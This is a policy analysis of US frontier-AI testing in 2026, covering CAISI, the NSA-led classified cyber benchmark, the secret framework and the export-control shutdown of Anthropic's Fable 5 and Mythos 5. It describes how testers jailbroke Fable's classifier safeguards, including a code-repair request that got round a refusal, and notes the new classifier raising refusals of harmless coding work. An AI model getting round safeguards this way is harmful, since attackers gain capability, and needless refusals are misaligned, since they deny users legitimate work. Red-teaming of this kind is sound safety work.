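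The third advantage is that NIST develops its methods in public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invites comments on a draft guide until 22 February 2027. ("Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.) Companies, their competitors and academics can all object before the method is settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* went through a similar consultation. Consultation is slow, though. Three months of comments on one draft is well over half of AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks.

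### Money, staff and legal footing

The centre's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Others quote $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund that the centre is spreading over two years. Using the $15 million figure, Transformer estimated in July that AISI had almost six times the centre's funding. AISI also had more than three times the staff.

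CAISI's regular budget of $10 million is small for this work. At the prices one evaluator quoted to Axios, the whole budget would buy between 100 and 200 unpublished vulnerabilities.

The difference may already show in results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. The absence of CAISI findings is suggestive, but a company might not be free to mention what testers found in a classified setting.

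Hardly anyone disputes that the centre needs more money. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors legislation on the centre, said it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Ten months after Kratsios spoke, the Associated Press still reported its funding as $10 million.

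The centre has technical talent but has struggled to keep a director. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment. The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026)). Arvind Raman, who already runs NIST, became acting director, and in November the centre still had no permanent one.

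By then there was a new worry about the centre's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. They may be right about the money, but the centre's findings will be less useful if readers suspect that politicians have vetted them.

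The centre has little legal protection against any of this, because it has no statute of its own. It rests on decisions by presidents and commerce secretaries, who have renamed it twice and could close it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill to put the centre into law passed the House Science Committee in June 2026. A statute would be useful even if it gave the centre no power over releases. Companies are lending the centre their most sensitive models, and they would have more reason to do so if they knew it would still exist, with the same job, after the next election.

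### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order creating the NSA-led tests, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government carried out the new order, and it came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could continue testing and sharing its results inside government. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that the centre already did, so the dispute may have been partly about who should do that work.

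Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June to ask them to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies build better tests. He also valued the centre's reports on DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He didn't object to the NSA's new role and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology.

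The centre published again within weeks. It finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released its 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on 17 July. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI followed on 23 July. NIST's list of AI news shows no new model assessment from then until early December, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 report.

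The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That was roughly right about test results, but the centre still published other work. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and CISA. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose models act outside their instructions during training or testing, the tenth of which is to share information publicly. The draft guide on uplift came out in November.

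The two July assessments are also both about Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. There are innocent reasons for this. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a report on one reveals little that a capable attacker couldn't find out alone, while an American company may have shared its model in confidence. Still, a government that publishes the weaknesses of foreign models but not those of its own companies' models will have trouble persuading other countries that it is a neutral tester. AISI's name on the Kimi K3 assessment probably made that assessment seem more neutral.

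Even the reports on Chinese models may have narrowed. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda. The administration had told the centre in its AI Action Plan to research these and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why officials had blocked the model reports and removed the material on the testing agreements.

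### What a published result gives away

Secrecy makes most sense for a working jailbreak. If testers published the exact wording that defeats Heron's safeguards, anyone could use it immediately. A score alone reveals less, but a criminal group can still use it to choose which model to pay for. Attackers can use a finding that Heron's filters miss one type of request to decide what to try. And if testers base a test on secret intelligence, even a description of it could reveal what American agencies know about a foreign hacking group.

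Publishing test questions also makes the results less reliable. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn to do well on those questions without gaining the same skill elsewhere. Scale kept the DualChem data out of circulation for this reason. Another NIST testing programme similarly grades models on data reserved for the purpose, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

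Publishing test results, on the other hand, lets people correct mistakes. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had made its hardest cyber range easier. The same mistake in a secret test could mislead ministers for months. Defenders also need the results. A criminal group can try out a public model itself, but a hospital's two-person IT team doesn't have time to, and a credible public warning might help the team get money to replace old equipment.

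The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public. The comparison makes publishing test results look a little safer than it is, since a car's crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Software flaws are a closer comparison. Researchers who find one usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish.

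Publication matters more for this centre than it would for a regulator, because the centre has few other ways to influence a company. A developer can ignore a private warning without consequence, but after a public one it has to explain itself to customers, insurers and Congress. Regular publication would also make political interference easier to spot. If the centre reported on every major model within, say, two months of release, people would notice a missing report.

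The US government also gains little by staying silent while Britain's AISI continues to publish. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range, and criminals can read that announcement as easily as American hospitals can.

DualChem suggests a sensible way to decide what to publish and what to withhold. Scale withheld the 600-question test set but released results for roughly 30 models. The models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had recognised as possibly dangerous. That last finding might encourage someone with bad intentions, but a set of correct answers would be much more useful to them.

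The equivalent for cyber tests would be to publish scores, numbers of runs and test conditions, but withhold the test items and any jailbreak or exploit that still works. Results on an unreleased model could wait until its launch, and a serious unrepaired flaw might justify a longer delay. But such a delay needs an end date, and none has been reported for the June pause.

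## Executive Order 14409: classified tests led by the NSA

Officials told CAISI to hold back its public reports while they carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June 2026. The order created a second American testing scheme, led by the NSA and far more secret than CAISI's. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's own secret systems. Under the order, it decides how good at hacking a model has to be before the government asks for early access. A model above that threshold is called a "covered frontier model". Of the five tasks, the NSA leads on measuring capability and setting the threshold, while the company formally keeps the decision on release.

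### From 90 days to 30

The order grew out of alarm over Mythos Preview. At the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, met technology companies and trade groups. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that some officials preferred to give the government first access to new models without any power to block them. The final order is close to that idea.

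Trump almost didn't sign the order. A leaked draft gave the government and selected companies a 90-day window before public release. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review would become licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the lead over China. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's camp reportedly wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory tests.

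The 2 June version kept the same structure but cut the window to at most 30 days. Sacks called this "a game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The cut also makes the testers' job more manageable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed to a recent three-month period in which six models came out. At that rate, testers would have about six models under review at any time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window.

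### What Section 3 requires

The testing scheme takes up less than a page of the official text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to write a classified benchmark, meaning a standard set of secret tests, and to design a voluntary framework for companies. It divides the work like this:

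| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Writing the benchmark and designing the framework | The Treasury; the Department of War, through the NSA director; Homeland Security, through the CISA director |
| Giving advice on both | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the Commerce Department, through the NIST director |
| Making the final determination on the threshold | The NSA director |
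| Giving advice on that determination | The National Cyber Director; the science adviser; the CISA director; others from the Department of War |

The order doesn't mention CAISI. CAISI's parent, NIST, advises on the design but is not listed as an adviser on the threshold. The government's most experienced civilian testers therefore have no guaranteed say in setting the threshold. Ball and Frazier's proposal for a short voluntary window, which the order otherwise resembles, assigned the testing to CAISI.

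The benchmark in subsection (a) covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never see the assessment of its own model.

The wording also leaves some doubt about how much the NSA director decides. "Such a determination" follows a phrase about the threshold, which suggests that the director only sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets the wording to mean that the director also decides which models have crossed it. The difference may not matter much in practice, since hardly anyone without access to the secret tests could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

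Under subsection (b), developers can ask whether a model counts as covered and give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with officials to choose trusted partners, the organisations that get a model before general release so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30 days run until the company releases the model to "other trusted partners", although press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no time limit on the partners' stage that follows.

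Under subsection (c), the disclaimer that Sacks's side cared about, nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the president couldn't lawfully have created one anyway without a statute allowing it. But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including export controls. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used those controls against two Anthropic models, which is one reason critics call the whole scheme de facto licensing.

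Under a standard clause near its end, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days instead of 30, its developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order, though it might have a claim under trade-secret law or any confidentiality terms it had signed.

### Heron goes to the NSA

Heron, the imaginary model that can take over a simulated network, would probably be a candidate for covered status. Its developer has more choice at some stages than at others.

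| Stage | What happens | The developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | The company asks whether Heron is covered | Free to ask or stay silent |
| Benchmark | The NSA runs its classified tests | Can withhold Heron before launch; afterwards the NSA can test the public version |
| Designation | Heron's results put it above the threshold | None |
| Government access | Officials examine Heron for up to 30 days | Free to refuse |
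| Trusted partners | The company and officials choose who gets early access | Shared, with no rule for settling disagreements |
| Public release | The company launches Heron | Its own decision, on paper |

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, summed up the third row in a post that Breaking Defense quoted: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right, but a company that declines could still launch its model without the label, because the order gives the NSA no right to a copy before release. The label also imposes no legal duty. Its effects would be indirect, for example if a hospital decided not to buy a model with that designation, or if Commerce officials treated it as a reason to use their own powers.

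Developers may find it harder to refuse the access stage than the table suggests. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Large developers sell to federal agencies and need officials' goodwill on many other matters. A company without government customers or foreign staff could refuse more easily, but no leading American developer fits that description.

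How much the process delays a participating company depends on how finished its model is when it hands it over. Suppose Heron's developer hands it over on 1 September. Officials use the full 30 days, and trusted partners then get three weeks to look for flaws in their systems. The public gets Heron on 22 October, 51 days after the handover. If the company spent those weeks finishing the model, it has lost little time, and Sacks is right. But in August officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. This improves testing, because an early version can differ a lot from the final one, but a company that follows the advice has to wait to release a product it could already sell.

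### The unpublished framework

The 60-day deadline for the framework was 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the framework was complete and had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official wouldn't describe the contents, and said that just because something was unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

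On 4 August officials walked a group of companies through the evaluation framework, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor reported that the government told the companies it would not publish the text but planned a public event to promote it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they described a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework leaves out open-weight models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified benchmark may define these terms more precisely, but a company without access to it has only the two vague phrases to go on. Several officials from across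 the administration share the review, so a company may have no single office to contact.

The sources also described secure storage for submitted models, detailed logs of who uses them, and limits on employees' access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, took this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the rule would be important, because companies often use new models internally for weeks before launch, and a dangerous model can do harm there too. But the order calls for protection against "insider risk" while the government has access, so the limits may apply to government employees instead. The published order doesn't settle which reading is right, and the two would affect a company very differently.

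Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials gave two reasons for secrecy, national security and the fact that the document is still changing. The second reason is weak, because NIST publishes drafts, collects objections and revises them, and a company needs to know the current rules even if they will change next year. National security is a better reason for withholding some details, such as where the government stores the models. Chilson told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". That seems about right, since someone who knows the test questions can train a model to score just below the threshold, but knowing how to apply for a review gives no such advantage.

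Secrecy also disadvantages some companies more than others. Semafor reported worry in the industry that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. Smaller developers and those that publish their weights told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Many companies are too far behind the frontier for the framework to cover them, and they may be glad to avoid the paperwork. The disadvantage is greatest for a company that is about to catch up. It has to plan its launch dates, storage and contracts around rules it hasn't read, while three of its largest competitors saw a draft and suggested changes.

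Congress also did not know how the process worked. On 3 August five senators wrote to the administration to ask which agencies decided what, what part the NSA played, and whether outside experts could help with the benchmark. They also asked how a company could submit technical evidence, have a decision reconsidered or appeal, and they requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. Senator Schiff's office (2026) published the letter. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

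### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act requests on 7 August with the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the export-control office, BIS. It sued them on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms and the criteria for access, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. It argues that new models were passing through the process every few weeks under rules nobody could check.

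In mid-September the science office made the first release, 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots of the grey pages. The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office responded for all four defendants and refused to release any of the documents on that list. The Information reported the refusal in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

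The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is more informative than the 132 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged internal discussion or advice |
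| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal discussion or advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August. It protects only properly classified information, and the official was explaining why the White House wouldn't publish an unclassified document. Officials may have classified the document since, or parts of it may repeat classified material. If only parts are classified, officials could release the rest, but they said in their letter that no part can be separated out. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

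The draft order is the only record the government offered on the scheme's legal basis, and it dates from three days after the cancelled ceremony. The lack of anything more specific is not much of a problem if the scheme is truly voluntary, because a president doesn't need a statute to invite companies to share their products, but it would become serious if officials used the scheme to force a company to do something it had refused.

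### Choosing trusted partners

The framework formalized what officials were already doing case by case. The dates on the 28 messages show that the government was approving trusted partners by 25 June, more than five weeks before the framework's text was final. On 26 June, Anthropic gave a government-approved group renewed access to one of its restricted models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group instead of the general public. OpenAI said it limited the launch at the government's request and that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

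The stated reason for withholding the names suggests how partners are selected. The government says the lists of partners derive from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office, so companies apparently propose customers and officials clear them. This makes some sense, since a developer knows which customers have the staff to use a powerful model, and the government may know that one of them has a security problem. But starting from customer lists will tend to favour organisations that already buy from the leading developers. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, and few of those are likely to be on such a list. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become partners. Their code is used in many other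 products, so excluding them would weaken the defence of everyone who uses it.

A place on the list is a large advantage. A bank that has Heron for three weeks before launch can repair its systems before criminals get the same tool, while a competitor off the list has to start on launch day. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that selection lets officials "pick winners and losers", though they think the cyber threat justifies it. The Center for American Progress imagines a worse case, in which an administration secretly approves the Republican National Committee before an election but not the Democratic one. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the present rules the excluded committee might never find out.

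Publishing every name could show attackers which organisations had not had time to prepare. Without revealing a customer list, the government could still publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry, let any organisation apply, and give a reason to those it turns down.

Allies have a similar problem. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It has not shut out Britain's AISI, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra about a week before its November launch. But AISI depends on companies' goodwill, and a secret American rule could limit what those companies are allowed to offer.

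### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA has much that CAISI lacks. Its staff break into networks professionally, so they can tell a model that is merely good at puzzles from one that would help a professional team. It also holds much of the intelligence on foreign hackers needed to set a sensible threshold. It has the secure buildings and cleared staff needed to protect an unreleased model from theft. Its testers can also use the agency's knowledge of unpublished flaws, which a civilian tester would have to find or buy.

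These are good reasons for the NSA to run tests and advise on the threshold, but weaker reasons for its director to make the final decision, because setting the threshold also means deciding how much delay businesses and defenders should accept. Intelligence officers have no special knowledge of how a three-week wait affects a hospital or a small software company.

The agency also wants to use these models itself. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that "we want access to all the models" and that the agency would take advantage of it. Defense One, which reported the remark, cautioned that "access" could mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy inside a government network. Kosiba didn't say whether any company had shown the NSA an unreleased model. In June, the same month the NSA was told to scrutinise the strongest models, a separate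 national security directive instructed intelligence and defence agencies, including the NSA, to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the NSA was already trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos. The agency had used it to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

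Suppose that during the 30-day review Heron finds a way into a type of router used by both foreign ministries and American hospitals. The NSA, as a tester and defender, should want the manufacturer to fix the flaw, but as a spy agency it might prefer to keep the flaw for its own use. The government has a separate review process for that conflict. The agency's interests could also affect its judgment of the model. It might delay a launch to keep Heron to itself for longer, or be lenient with a developer whose cooperation it needed. Because the agency could be biased in either direction, an outsider can't simply correct for a known bias, as one can with a company testing its own product.

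The NSA also has a stake in release decisions as a customer. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute in June. The agency is also part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked part of the government's action. The NSA kept working with the company through exceptions. But if the agency designated an Anthropic model for a bad reason, the company would struggle to prove it without seeing the threshold or the result.

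Outsiders would also find it difficult to catch honest mistakes, like AISI's misconfigured router. The NSA could reduce this risk without making anything public by showing a company's security-cleared engineers the full results and test conditions and giving them time to reply. The order allows this but doesn't require it. Outside laboratories could provide another check.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a more basic change. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, but it could get that without letting the NSA make the final decision. CAISI's taskforce already includes NSA staff, and a civilian director could take their classified findings as advice.

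Kosiba said that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Those checks are a safeguard against illegal surveillance, but the statement doesn't explain what happens to a model that a developer submits for testing. The order requires appropriate limits on how the government uses such models, and those limits should be in the seven-page framework. If the White House published just that part, companies and the public could see whether the NSA may use a model against a foreign network after receiving it for a security review.

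## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down worldwide. The department had taken on two of the five tasks, deciding about release and enforcing the decision, under export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technical information. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but it is a large part of why critics don't believe that the government's testing scheme is voluntary.

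### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners with its cyber safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. These were mainly classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and pass anything resembling hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model.

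Before Fable went on sale, the US government, AISI and private testers joined Anthropic's staff in attacking its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step work within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank paper that cites Anthropic's system card. Anthropic still concluded in the system card that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

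US officials also knew the launch date. Anthropic had notified them several times and they did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nobody in government had the job of clearing the model, so the think tank CEPA goes too far in describing it as "reviewed and cleared" by the government.

Some officials were also already uneasy about who had access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The administration had approved 111 organisations to use it, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report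 that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern, including those of other companies' models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported. The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings, according to Digital Today, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient.

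The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "You're making the wrong decision", but Amodei would not withdraw them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

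Lutnick required a licence for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide" and for any access by a foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried by NewsTimes as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He gave no reason. For individuals, "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered many of Anthropic's employees in the United States, including researchers the company might have needed to fix the problem.

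### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks posted the administration's version of events on X the next day. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown a jailbreak that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

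Anthropic described a narrow trick that had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same material and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

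Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. Fable had refused to review code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which involves finding the same problems. Moussouris calls this ordinary defensive work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* and argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) accepts in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws, but notes that it did not unlock the ability that set Mythos apart, linking flaws into a whole attack.

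The public evidence on the jailbreak itself favours Anthropic. Its comparison is specific, and if a small, older model can write the same code, Fable gave an attacker little that was new. But Anthropic chose both the comparison and the outside reviewer, and outsiders have not seen Amazon's paper or the NSA's review of it. The comparison also covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it can't show what the same jailbreak would have got Fable to do on harder ones, although Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

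The jailbreak is also a poor explanation for the whole order. Mythos 5 had gone to trusted partners with Fable's safeguards already lifted, so a way around those safeguards was no reason to restrict it. Officials' worry about who those partners were explains that part of the order better. A third possible motive is hostility to Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order made that motive harder to dismiss. But hostility can't be the full explanation, because two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms, to hold back a model too.

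The order also cut off defenders' access to the models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so a ban on two of them would do little to stop attackers.

### How Anthropic got its models back

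Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version without cyber safeguards returned before the one with them. Officials apparently trusted a list of known users more than Anthropic's filters.

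On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 became available again to customers worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so Moussouris was partly right about the downside for defenders. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported and doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new one.

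CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary includes no scores, and CAISI was under orders at the time to pause its public reports on models. The praise seems to cover the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If so, and if the summary is accurate, the government's own civilian testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order, which is awkward for the administration.

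The settlement also included promises about future models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic set out what it was offering:

- early access for government testers to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help;
- quick warnings about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
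- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

Part of this continued Anthropic's existing work with CAISI. Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposals, but it made them while the government was deciding whether the company could resume selling its main product. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Lutnick described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than repairing a filter.

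Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability and breadth, but higher for ease of discovery, since many programmers might make the same request by accident. Someone would still have to decide how much each score counts, but with such a scale the two sides could have argued about the same four criteria on 12 June. CNAS suggests a similar scale and would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government responds. In this case, those tests would have quickly shown whether Anthropic was right about the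 other models.

### The letter and the law behind it

Export control normally works through public lists. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs, sort controlled items into numbered categories, and an exporter can look up whether an item needs a licence for a given country. With an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. The order to Anthropic was far broader, since it covered every foreign person in the world.

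Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for concern about that risk, given what the models can reportedly do, but no precedent for applying the provision to everyone regardless of country. The government could argue that a Chinese agent can pose online as a Canadian and that Anthropic couldn't check, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product that a spy might find useful.

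The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter asking whether the department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that, in their reading, the same section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

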